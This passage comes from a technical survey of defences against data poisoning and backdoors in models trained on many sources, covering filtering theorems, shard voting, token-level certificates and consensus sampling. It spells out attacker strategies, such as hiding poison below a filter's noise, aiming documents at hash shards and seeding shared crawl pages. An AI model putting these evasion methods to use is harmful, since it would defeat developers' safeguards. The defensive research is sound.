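Konstantinov and colleagues' second theorem shows that limiting the attacker to certain sources is not enough to remove the floor. It covers any learner that merges the sources and then applies a method designed for a single dataset, however robust that method is. For some populations, even a fixed-set adversary can push such a learner's error above α/(8(1 − α)) with probability greater than 1 in 20, however large the sources are. For two corrupted sources out of ten, this bound is 3.1 per cent.

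The attack again forces a tie. Suppose each of the ten sources has 1,000 examples, and one question comes up in 12.5 per cent of ordinary cases. The eight clean sources contain about 1,000 correct answers to it. The attacker counts them and writes the same number of wrong answers into its two sources, which have room for 2,000. The merged data then contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and if the learner guesses wrong, it errs on 12.5 per cent of ordinary cases.

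The attack is obvious if the learner keeps the sources separate. Each clean source has about 125 identical answers to the question, while the attacker's two sources average 500 opposite answers each. A model that answers correctly makes no errors on the clean sources but is marked wrong on half of the examples in the corrupted ones. This discrepancy of about 0.5 far exceeds the chance variation of around 0.03 for sources of this size. To pass the filter, an attacker has to plant far fewer wrong answers, and the share that can pass shrinks as the sources grow.

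Dilution can reduce general damage, but a developer who discards the source labels gives up any guarantee of removing it.

### Why more sources can't replace more data per source

The third theorem shows that, in the same worst-case sense, an attacker can push any learner's error above α/(8m), even if the learner uses the source labels. This bound doesn't depend on N, so if the corrupted fraction stays the same, the only way to reduce it is to use larger sources rather than more of them.

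The proof relies on questions so rare that most sources don't cover them. Suppose there are 1,000 sources with 100 examples each, 200 of the sources are corrupted, and a question comes up once in 1,000 cases. About 76 of the 800 clean sources contain it. The attacker copies those 76 sources in full, reverses the answer to the rare question in each copy, and fills the remaining corrupted sources with harmless examples. The learner then has 76 sources supporting each answer, and the two groups match in every other respect. With 10,000 sources and the same share corrupted, it would have about 760 supporting each answer.

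Larger sources break the tie. If each source had 1,000 examples, about 506 of the 800 clean sources would contain the question, against the attacker's 200. A wrong guess does little harm in this example, since the question makes up only 0.1 per cent of cases. But a clean majority among all the sources does not guarantee a correct answer to a question that only a minority of them cover. An invented backdoor trigger is the extreme case, since only the attacker's documents contain it.

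The attacker's contribution shrinks as α/√m in the upper bound but as α/m in this lower bound. Konstantinov and colleagues cite earlier work that found a lower bound of order α/√m for some estimation problems, so the upper bound may be close to the truth in many cases.

### Adding a trusted reference set

A developer usually can't verify that most of its sources are clean. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, replaced that assumption with a small reference set that the developer trusts and that represents the intended task. Their method measures the discrepancy between each source and the reference set, then gives each source a weight for training. It chooses weights w_i, which are at least zero and add up to 1, to minimise

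Σ w_i·d(S_i, S_T) + λ·√(Σ w_i²/m_i),

where S_T is the reference set and m_i is the number of examples in source i. The first term penalises weight on sources that differ from the reference set. The second penalises reliance on too few examples, and it is smallest when each source's weight is proportional to its size.

The number λ sets the balance between the two. A very large λ amounts to merging all the sources, and a λ of zero puts all the weight on the source closest to the reference set. The developer picks λ by testing several values on the reference data. If the reference set also counts as a source, the other sources get no weight when all of their discrepancies exceed λ/√m_T, where m_T is the size of the reference set. A larger reference set lowers this threshold, which makes the rule stricter about including other sources.

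In the first experiments, the task was to classify Amazon reviews of 957 products as positive or negative. For each product, the learner had 100 trusted reviews and 100 reviews of every other product, and Konstantinov and Lampert tested it on 500 more. Their method did modestly better than two simple baselines, with an error rate of 28.9 per cent, compared with 30.1 per cent for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2 per cent for merging everything. Three methods that trained a model on each source and took some kind of median did worse than both baselines, at 32.5 to 32.9 per cent. Nobody had tampered with these reviews, so the experiment tested how well the methods handled less relevant data.

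In the second set of experiments, Konstantinov and Lampert divided 30,000 animal photographs into 60 sources of 500, used one as the trusted reference set and corrupted some of the other 59. They tested six kinds of corruption, such as shuffled labels, blurred images and swapped colour channels, on each of 85 classification tasks, giving 510 comparisons for each number of corrupted sources. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, their method was clearly better than merging in 468 comparisons and clearly better than the reference set alone in 442. It was never clearly worse than either. With all 59 corrupted, it matched the reference set alone in every comparison.

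These results show that a trusted reference can replace a clean majority, since the method worked with 85 per cent of the sources corrupted. The median methods, which rely on a majority, held up fairly well until about half of the sources were bad. Blanc's result supports the same conclusion for a single dataset, because a trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs lowers the floor from 1.5η to η. However, the corruptions in the experiments were crude. The researchers applied each one to every example in a corrupted source, and none was a backdoor or was adapted to the defence.

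### Poison too rare to show up

The theorems show that a corrupted source either stands out or does little damage to average error. A backdoor can avoid standing out because it barely affects that average. The calculation below follows from the definition of discrepancy, but nobody has tested it in an experiment.

Suppose a source contains 100 million documents and an attacker has replaced 250 of them, which was enough for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. If each document's loss, the measure of error in training, is between 0 and 1, the replacement can change any model's average loss on that source by at most 250/100,000,000, or 2.5 in a million. It can therefore change the source's discrepancy from any other source by no more than that. Chance variation between two clean sources of this size is about 1/√100,000,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is 40 times larger,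 so the corrupted source passes the filter.

The usual loss for language models has no upper limit, so a document of gibberish could count for more than 1. Even if each poisoned document counted ten times as much, the shift would be a quarter of the chance variation.

The theorems require more data per source, but a fixed number of poisoned documents is harder to detect in a larger source. With 250 poisoned documents in a source of m, the attacker's effect on the average is 250/m and the noise is about 1/√m. The ratio is 250/√m, which falls as m grows. An attacker can hide roughly √m documents in a source of m, which in this case means 10,000 poisoned documents.

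By the same formula, comparison could work on small sources. The effect of 250 poisoned documents equals the noise when m is 62,500, so they might be visible in a much smaller source. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack to succeed. Ninety examples would shift the average by up to 9 per cent in a set of 1,000, where the noise is about 3 per cent, but by only 0.09 per cent in a set of 100,000, where the noise is about 0.3 per cent. These estimates are favourable because discrepancy is a maximum over all candidate models, so the chance variation grows with the models' flexibility. With flexible models, the source would have to be even smaller.

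A trusted reference set doesn't fix this, because the noise depends mainly on the smaller of the two samples. With a reference set of 500 examples, the noise is around 4 per cent.

The theorem still holds when the backdoored source passes. With ten such sources and two corrupted, the rate allows an excess loss of about 0.55/√m, or 5.5 in 100,000. If the trigger appears in one ordinary input per million, a model that fails on every triggered input adds only one in a million to its average loss. The guarantee would constrain the backdoor only if the trigger appeared in more than about one input in 18,000, and a rare trigger that an attacker invents and types in later is far less frequent than that.

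Iofinova and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. A manipulation with a low discrepancy does not harm accuracy, but it can still make a model unfair to a particular group. They therefore added a second distance, called disparity, which is the largest difference in apparent fairness that any candidate model shows between two sources, and a third that compares the sizes of the groups. Their filter has to measure each kind of harm the developer cares about.

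A similar fix for backdoors would have to measure behaviour on triggered inputs, and the developer doesn't know the trigger. The developer could instead compare how often each phrase occurs in different sources. This would flag a phrase that occurs 250 times in one corpus and never in nine others of the same size, but it would also flag a huge number of ordinary phrases, including product names, jargon and usernames, and the developer would have little to separate the planted one from the rest. An attacker could also use a common phrase as the trigger, or an ordinary-looking file path like the one that Hu and colleagues tested.

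### Attacks that imitate ordinary variation

*Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (Tian, Li and Avella Medina, 2026) shows that comparing sources also gets harder as the number of quantities to estimate grows. It considers estimating d numbers from several sources, each with m examples, when an attacker controls a fraction α of the sources. In principle, a method can limit the attacker's damage to order α/√m. But several popular methods, including ones that score how far out each source lies and drop the outliers, allow damage of order α√(d/m) in the worst case.

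The extra factor of √d arises because chance errors add up over many dimensions. With d = 10,000 and m = 1,000,000, a clean source's estimate typically lies about √(d/m) = 0.1 from the truth, although its error in any single direction is only about 0.001. A corrupted source can therefore place its estimate 0.1 away in one chosen direction without being unusually far from the truth. If two sources out of ten choose the same direction, the average moves by 0.02 in that direction, 100 times the 0.0002 that the best method would allow.

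Tian and colleagues propose a method that analyzes the sources jointly. Corrupted sources that all push the same way create unusual spread in that direction, which the method filters out. They prove that the method comes close to the best possible rate, but only under assumptions about the shape of the loss that large neural networks generally don't satisfy.

An attacker can do damage using only genuine data. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, analysed an attacker who controls some of the parties that supply data. Each corrupted party's data stays within a statistical distance p of what it would honestly have sent. To choose an example, the attacker draws an honest one and simulates how training might go from there. It keeps the example if the simulated model fails in the desired way, and otherwise usually draws again. The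 attacker's data therefore has correct labels if the honest data does. With k of m parties corrupted, the attack raises the average error on a chosen target by an amount proportional to p·k/m.

The proof guarantees only a small increase in the failure rate. Suppose the attacker fully controls a fifth of the parties, and the model would otherwise get the target wrong half the time. The variance of the outcome is then 0.25, and the informal version of the theorem gives an increase of about half of 0.2 times that variance, so the failure rate rises from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. The effect also depends on the outcome being uncertain, so it would fade where ample clean data makes the model's answer nearly certain. This helps reconcile the attack with Konstantinov and colleagues' theorem, in which the corruption loses its effect as the sources grow. Still, inspecting individual records would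 not catch this attacker, since each record is real and the attacker cheats only in choosing which records to contribute.

### Honest sources that differ

So far, the clean sources have all been samples from one population. Real corpora come from different populations, so the filter needs a higher threshold to keep the clean sources, which also lets corrupted sources differ more from the target population and still pass. Suppose every clean source can differ from the target by a discrepancy of up to g. Two clean sources can then differ by 2g, so the threshold has to be at least 2g. At that threshold, a corrupted source that passes can be as much as 3g from the target. If g is 0.05 and a fifth of the sources are corrupted, the attacker can shift the measured average error by up to 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. The derivation is the same as for the first theorem, with g in place of s(m),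 but g doesn't shrink as the sources grow.

An unusual honest source can look exactly like a corrupted one. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) proves that, even when most sources are clean, no method can always find a single model that works for every honest source. In the proof, the same answers are correct for every source, but the sources cover different questions. All but two contain only one easy question. The other two contain only a second question and give opposite answers to it, because one of them is corrupted. The learner can't tell which one, even with unlimited data and only one corrupted source among thousands, because no other source covers that question.

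Often only a few of a developer's sources cover a given question. If only two of ten corpora cover a rare disease and they contradict each other, the other eight can't show which is right, even if all eight are clean. A developer therefore needs a clean majority among the sources that cover each question.

Qiao's solution is to give each source its own model. His algorithm looks for a large group of sources whose data a single model can fit, tests that model on each source, and sets aside the sources it fits. It repeats this with the remaining sources until corrupted ones could make up a tenth of those left, then trains separately on each. With n sources, of which up to a fraction η may be corrupted, the total data needed is on the order of ηn + ln n times what a single source would require. Ignoring constants, that is about 15 times for 100 sources with up to ten corrupted, compared with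 100 times for training on each source separately.

Qiao also showed that the ηn part is unavoidable. Suppose only one honest source has information that the other honest sources lack, and ten corrupted sources each imitate it with different false answers. The learner can't tell which of the eleven is honest, so it has to collect enough data to learn from every one of them.

This doesn't help much with a language model, for two reasons. First, the algorithm searches through subsets of sources, which takes time exponential in the number of sources. The search would be manageable for ten corpora, but Qiao conjectures that no fast algorithm can save much data when more than a few sources are corrupted. Second, and more basically, separate models are useful when each source is a user who wants a model for their own needs, as in Qiao's example of speech recognition. A corrupted user then gets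 a useless model, and nobody else is affected. A developer who trains one model for everyone still has to decide whether to include the odd source.

The size of the honest differences also limits how much sources can learn from each other. Tian and colleagues quote a lower bound from earlier work on the error in estimating each clean source's own d parameters:

√(d/(mN)) + min(g, √(d/m)) + α/√m,

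where g is now the largest distance between a clean source's true parameters and a common centre. The middle term can't exceed √(d/m), which is the error from using a single source alone. Once honest sources differ by more than that, the bound leaves no room for a gain from the others. Large corpora reach this point easily, because √(d/m) shrinks as m grows and the differences between corpora don't.

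*On the Conflict of Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) goes further. It considers participants who train together by exchanging model updates, each ignoring updates too far from its own. It argues that a participant who knows enough to set the cut-off correctly already knows enough to learn alone, so any cut-off that prevents manipulation also prevents learning. This seems too strong as a general rule, because Konstantinov and Lampert's weighted method did better than the trusted data alone on both the reviews and the photographs. But their experiments did not include attackers who adapt to the filter, which the 2024 paper is about.

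A developer could reduce the problem by comparing only similar sources, such as news corpora with other news corpora. Each group would then need its own clean majority, which requires at least three sources, and in a group of three the attacker has to corrupt only two. Developers are least likely to find three separate sources on specialised subjects, where an attacker's false claims would also be hardest to recognise.

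## Training separate models and combining their answers

A developer who compares corpora before training has to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The developer can avoid this by training a separate model on each part of the data, giving every model the same input and combining their answers. When the attacker types the trigger, the clean models receive it too, so any disagreement between them and a poisoned model appears on that input. The drawbacks are that each model learns from less data and every answer requires running several models.

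### Shards, votes and certificates

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) develops this approach for classifiers. It splits a single training set into k parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. A hash function turns each example into a whole number (for images, the sum of the pixel values), and the remainder after dividing that number by k determines the example's shard. Because the number depends only on the example itself, an attacker can't move the example to a different shard by adding, deleting or reordering others. The k models vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes is the prediction.

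Adding or deleting one training example changes one shard, and therefore at most one vote. This leads to a certificate, a number of added or deleted examples that provably can't change the answer to a given input. Suppose 150 of 210 models label an image as a stop sign and 60 as a speed limit. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns a stop-sign vote into a speed-limit vote, which narrows the gap of 90 by two. The two classes tie at 105 votes each after 45 poisoned examples, so, ties aside, the answer can withstand about 45. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed ordering of the classes, which gives the exact formula

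ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 0 if the ordering favours the winner and 1 if it favours the runner-up. Here ρ is 45 or 44. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in another shard. A certificate of 45 therefore covers 45 planted examples but only 22 altered ones.

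The proof assumes that a single bad example gives the attacker complete control of a model, and it puts no limit on what the example contains. The developer doesn't need to start with a clean dataset. If the data already contain 40 planted examples and the certificate for some input is 45, deleting those 40 would not change the answer, so the poison has had no effect on it. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The developer can compute a certificate for each input as it arrives, without knowing whether it contains a trigger.

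In practice, the same shard must always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each shard and fixed the random seeds.

### The accuracy lost to small shards

With k models, a certificate can't exceed k/2, so strong guarantees need many shards, which leave each model with few examples. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column is the largest number of added or deleted examples for which the method could still guarantee correct answers on half the test images.

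| Dataset | Shards | Examples per shard | Accuracy of one shard's model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
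| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On the digits, the vote among 3,000 models classified more than 93 per cent of test images correctly without poison. With poison amounting to about 0.8 per cent of the training set, it was still guaranteed to be correct on half of the test images. On the photographs, which are harder to learn, both the accuracy and the guarantee shrank as the number of shards grew.

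Wang and Feizi tested the method on a larger problem, 1.28 million reduced-size photographs in 1,000 classes. A single model trained on all of them was right 52.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.9 per cent with voting among three models and to 18.3 per cent with voting among 16. The certificate for 16 models covers at most eight images. Accuracy fell much less on an easier version of the task, from 97.0 per cent to 83.2 per cent with 16 models, when a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the top 100.

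One rule of thumb for choosing the number of shards is to divide the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs to reach the target accuracy. If the dataset has N examples and each model needs n, the developer can use about N/n shards and certify robustness to at most about N/(2n) poisoned examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general upper limit on robustness to poisoning. If the conjecture is true, shard voting with the most data-efficient learning method comes within a constant factor of the best robustness any defence can achieve.

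This is discouraging for pretraining, because developers of the largest language models tend to want all the text they can get. N/n is then close to one, and the data can be split into very few shards. Fine-tuning is more promising, since a pretrained model may need only a few hundred examples to learn a new task.

Small shards reduce accuracy much less when the models share a large body of material that the developer can trust. In Levine and Feizi's experiments with an attacker who could change only the labels on images, every model learned general visual features from all the images without labels, then used the labels in its own shard. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards, accuracy was 89.0 per cent, compared with 44.5 per cent without this shared learning, and the vote tolerated 392 changed labels.

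The extra computation comes mainly when the models are used. Splitting the data doesn't increase the total amount of training, and each model can be smaller because it has less to learn. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each model's layers by √k, where k is the number of models, because computation grows roughly with the square of the width. Training 16 such models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model. However, classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15, because the narrow models were not a full 16 times smaller.

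Later methods get larger certificates from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data more finely and uses each piece to train several models, whose training sets overlap in a planned pattern. Run-off election adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes. Temporal aggregation groups the training data by when the developer collected it, which protects against attacks that start late or last only briefly.

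### Why voting can work beyond its certificate

Wang and Feizi also planted real backdoors by adding a black square to some training images and relabelling them. With 32 poisoned images, the backdoor worked 70 per cent of the time on the single model but 23 per cent of the time on a vote among 16 models. With a one-pixel square and 1,281 poisoned images, the rates were 67 per cent and 0.4 per cent. A certificate for 16 shards covers at most eight poisoned images, so it can't explain either result.

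They attribute the difference to what they call poisoning overfitting, in which an attack becomes less effective as the training set shrinks, even if the poisoned percentage stays the same. Hashing spreads 1,281 poisoned images over 16 shards, leaving about 80 in each, which was apparently too few for a model to learn such a faint trigger. Pooling is a weak defence because an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, but that dependence helps the defender here because each model trains on only a fraction of them.

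The protection fails once every shard holds enough poison, because all the models then vote for the same wrong answer. With the larger square and 384 poisoned images, or about 24 per shard, the backdoor succeeded against the 16-model vote more than 97 per cent of the time.

### Voting on generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends shard voting to language models. Each token a language model writes influences the ones after it, so a certificate for the tenth token does not hold if the attacker can change the third. The ensemble therefore votes on each token and adds the winner to the text before voting on the next. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate among its tokens.

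The certificates cover two properties. Stability means that the attacker can't change any token. Validity means that the attacker can't cause a particular harmful output, which is easier to guarantee because many changes to a text are harmless. Suppose 220 models vote on the next token, with 150 for the leader, 60 for the runner-up and 10 for a token that would begin a dangerous instruction. The attacker needs to control about 45 of the models that voted for the leader to make the runner-up win, but about 70 to make the dangerous token win, because switching 70 votes ties it with the leader at 80 each.

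In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on each to choose among 150 software tools. The median certificate was 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, just under the maximum of 250. The vote picked the right tool 67 per cent of the time, up from 40 per cent before fine-tuning. They don't compare this with a model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost to sharding is unknown. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 for a single model. More hardware would remove the delay but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

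Longer text was harder to certify. The researchers split a set of human preference judgements into 20 shards and used them to train three models of one to four billion parameters. With one poisoned example allowed, plain voting guaranteed on average only about the first six tokens of an answer against any change, and run-off voting about eight. With nine poisoned examples, the averages were half a token or less for plain voting and about one token for run-off voting. When the researchers certified each answer on its own, guarantees of validity covered more tokens, averaging 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example and eight or nine tokens with nine examples.

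The same 20-shard ensembles also did well when tested against an attack. The researchers poisoned about 10 per cent of the preference data so that a trigger phrase made the model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. For one model, the attack's success rate fell from 48.9 per cent to 5.7 per cent. No certificate applies at that level of poisoning. Part of the improvement may come from shorter training, since each shard model trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000.

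These guarantees apply only to fine-tuning data. Every model in an ensemble starts from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in all of them and could determine the outcome of every vote.

### Consensus sampling

Token-by-token voting makes models wait for each other, while voting on whole answers fails because two models almost never write the same paragraph. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare probabilities instead. A language model can compute how likely it would have been to write any given text, including one that another model wrote. Their algorithm takes k models, a number s of them that the user assumes to be safe, and a limit of R rounds:

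1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models would have written exactly that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain, which means declining to answer.

With three models and s = 2, if the models give an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.025/0.03, or 83 per cent. If a backdoored model gives a planted answer a probability of 0.5 and the other two each give it 0.0001, the algorithm accepts it about 0.06 per cent of the time.

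The algorithm guarantees that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The chance that a round ends with a particular answer is the answer's average probability over all k models, from step 1, times the ratio in step 3. This equals the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give that answer, which can't exceed the average over the s safest models. Adding this up over all unsafe answers and over R rounds gives the bound. If the safe models produce unsafe answers once in a million times and R is 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the other models do.

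The method doesn't require a definition of "unsafe", because the bound holds for every possible set of answers. The bound also covers triggered inputs. Kalai and colleagues note that an attacker would have to put the same backdoor into more than k − s models to get a planted answer through.

The bound is useful only if the algorithm answers. It abstains with probability exactly (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of rounds and Z is calculated by averaging the s smallest probabilities the models give each possible answer, then adding up these averages over all answers. Z is large when the models give similar probabilities to the same answers. When most of the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap between the safe models divided by s. In the three-model case, an overlap of 0.2 gives a Z of at least 0.1. The algorithm then abstains at most 35 per cent of the time with 10 rounds and 1.5 per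 cent with 40, but going from 10 rounds to 40 loosens the risk bound by a factor of four. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can beat this trade-off in the worst case.

They tested consensus sampling in two small experiments. In the first, three artificial sources produced random 64-bit strings, and one source hid a secret message in its strings. Consensus sampling suppressed longer messages more strongly because the honest sources were less likely to produce them by chance. The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open image generator, on 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third invisibly hid a made-up credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, but it abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with one round, 23 with two, 10 with three and none with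 four.

Kalai and colleagues call the image experiment a sanity check, and it was an easy case. The two honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the tampered source gave all its probability to its own images. This made Z about one half, so the abstention rate should roughly halve with each round.

### When honest models overlap too little

Different models trained on different data won't overlap nearly as well. Kalai and colleagues warn that even benign language models may have very little overlap, and cite earlier experiments that found this even among models trained by identical methods. Small differences in wording or punctuation can add up over a long answer. As a rough example, suppose two safe models' overlap shrinks by 1 per cent with each token. After 500 tokens it is about 0.007. If Z is at its guaranteed minimum, which is half the overlap, the algorithm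 needs around 210 rounds to answer half the time, and its risk bound is 210 times that of the safe models.

Overlap may decline more slowly in practice. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model continuing a text tends to match its style, so an early difference in punctuation need not reduce overlap later. Short answers from a fixed set of options are easier still, since overlap on a yes-or-no question just means the models agree. They also suggest having several large models write short hints for one small, trusted model, which then writes the final answer. They leave most of this to future work.

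Models trained in different ways are more likely to fail independently, but their outputs are less likely to overlap. The honest differences between corpora that make a filter too lenient therefore also make consensus sampling abstain too often.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model, on separate datasets. Both datasets taught the model to end each answer with a joke, which represented a useful skill. Each dataset also taught it to begin answers with that dataset's own particular word, which represented poison. With only one of the two models assumed to be safe, consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, because nearly every answer began with one model's special word, which the other model would almost never have written.

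Their own method gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If one model gives a planted word a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.001, the word gets 0.001 before rescaling, whereas averaging would give it about 0.45. The researchers used this rule to write new answers to the training questions and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, so that only one model has to run afterwards. The new model ended 301 of 320 answers with a joke and never used either special word.

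A related rule, which changes the original model only where all the fine-tuned models changed in the same direction, worked even when most sources were bad. Narang and colleagues trained four models to recognise what a user wants, and also trained up to three of them on harmful medical advice. One clean model was enough to block the harmful behaviour the other three had learned. The combined model gave bad medical advice in 2.5 to 5 per cent of its answers, and its accuracy on the original task was 86 to 88 per cent, as good as that of the four models.

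The same veto can also block useful skills. When the researchers removed the jokes from one of four datasets, the lowest-probability rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. Requiring support from three models instead of four raised that to 104, but it weakened the protection. In the medical experiment, this looser rule gave bad advice in 1 of 80 answers with one bad source, 13 with two and 36 with three, although two bad sources were not supposed to be enough. The evidence is also narrower than the set-up suggests, because the models in that experiment differed in random seed and in which advice they received, not in who had collected the data. Narang and colleagues didn't test sources that adapt to the rule.

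### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant of consensus sampling that never abstains. It follows the original algorithm for R rounds, recording the rejected answers. If all R rounds fail, it shortlists up to s of the answers that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the answer with the highest total. This is meant to stop hostile models from blocking good answers by giving them very low probabilities.

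The risk bound gains an extra term:

risk ≤ R·μ + (1 − Z)^R·ρ,

where μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ is the chance that the fallback step returns something unsafe. The paper treats the extra term as negligible, which is right when the models overlap well. But (1 − Z)^R is the original algorithm's abstention rate, so the term matters precisely in the cases where consensus sampling would have stayed silent. With a Z of 0.0033, as in the 500-token illustration, and 100 rounds, (1 − Z)^R is 0.72, and the bound then depends almost entirely on ρ. The fallback is also open to abuse when R is no larger than s. The shortlist then includes every rejected answer, and a hostile model can raise the total for its own answer by assigning it a probability close to 1.

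The experiments simulated the hostile models and used probabilities derived from Qwen models, with 8,000 repetitions. The paper's "safe rate" is the share of requests answered by a safe model, so abstentions lower the original algorithm's safe rate. The table adds the remainder, which is the share answered by an unsafe model.

| Setting | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | Abstained |
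|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Unsafe models in the minority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe models colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models colluding | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The new method returns far more answers from safe models, and a larger proportion of its answers come from them. It also returns answers from unsafe models about twice as often. Which method is better depends on how much harm a bad answer does compared with no answer. Abstaining seems safer against backdoors, where one bad answer may be enough to cause serious harm. But an unsafe model's answer is not necessarily harmful, and the experiments did not test whether these answers were harmful.

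### What it costs to poison five shards

The next calculation is an untested extrapolation. It assumes that a model needs about 250 poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, as in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, and that this number is the same for a model trained on a fifth of the data. If the developer trains five models, each on a different fifth, and follows the majority, the attacker has to poison three of them. That takes about 750 documents, compared with about 250 for a single model trained on all the data.

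| How the developer fills the five shards | What the attacker has to plant |
|---|---|
| By hashing, with a secret hash function | About 1,250 documents anywhere in the data |
| By hashing, with a hash function the attacker knows | About 750 documents, aimed at three shards |
| By source, with separate upstream origins | 250 documents in each of three sources, or 750 |
| By source, with one crawl feeding all five | 250 web pages |

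Hashing scatters poisoned documents evenly across the five shards, so an attacker who needs 250 in each of three shards must plant about 1,250. An attacker who knows the hash function could instead reword each document until it lands in a chosen shard, which would take about five tries per document. Wang and Feizi's version of the hash uses randomly chosen weights, which makes this much harder if the developer keeps the weights secret.

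Dividing by source lets an attacker succeed with fewer documents than hashing does, but the attacker must corrupt more suppliers. Corrupting one supplier gives control of only one vote out of five, however many documents that supplier provides. With hashing, the same supplier's documents would spread across all the shards, and 1,250 of them would be enough to win. Narang and colleagues similarly note that certificates that count examples offer little protection when a hostile source can corrupt everything it contributes. Hashing is therefore better against someone who can plant a limited number of web pages, and dividing by source is better against a dishonest supplier.

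How much an attacker must poison also depends on the rule for combining answers. Consensus sampling with s set to three also requires the attacker to poison three of the five models. A rule that requires all five to agree would force the attacker to plant 250 documents in each of the five sources, but the combined system could then lose a skill that four sources teach if the fifth does not.

This defense fails if all five sources include the same poisoned pages. Each model would learn the backdoor from the same 250 pages, and the trigger would make all five give the planted answer. Merging the sources and dividing them again by hashing would help with exact copies, because identical pages always land in the same shard and each shard would get only about 50 different poisoned pages. But pages that differ by even a few characters hash differently. If each source processed the crawl in its own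 way, the 250 pages would become 1,250 slightly different documents, about 250 in each shard.

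## What independence between sources requires

The comparison filter, shard voting and consensus sampling all depend on counting clean sources. Two corpora count as two sources only if they are independent, and people use "independent" to mean at least five different things.

- Separate publishers: different organisations release the sources.
- Separate filters: the organisations select and clean their data with different rules or software.
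- Separate origins: no web page, crawl, encyclopedia or model contributed to both sources.
- Unrelated failures: learning that one source is corrupt doesn't change the probability that the other is. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A)·P(B).
- Separate costs: corrupting one source doesn't make the other cheaper to corrupt, so an attacker who wants both pays the full price of each.

A developer can often check sources' publishers, filters and origins from documentation and provenance records, but cross-checking depends on other properties. To protect against accidents, the sources must fail independently, so that the probability of several failing together is the product of their individual failure probabilities. To protect against an attacker, each source must take separate effort to corrupt, so that corrupting a majority of five takes three times as much effort as corrupting one.

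No property that a developer can check guarantees that two sources are independent. Two publishers can release the same poisoned page because both started from one crawl, and two filters can both keep it, since well-made poison resembles ordinary text. Requiring separate origins is stricter but still not enough, because one script can post the same false claim on a hundred unconnected websites. Two collections with no page in common may also sit on servers that share an administrator password.

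Sources can also fail together even when an attacker must pay to corrupt each one separately. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a wealthy attacker decides to corrupt all five sources and pays for each in turn. Either all five fail or none do. Conversely, two corpora may have failed only on unrelated occasions for years because nobody had yet stolen the password that opens both, even though that one theft would be enough to corrupt them together.

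### Five difficult pairs

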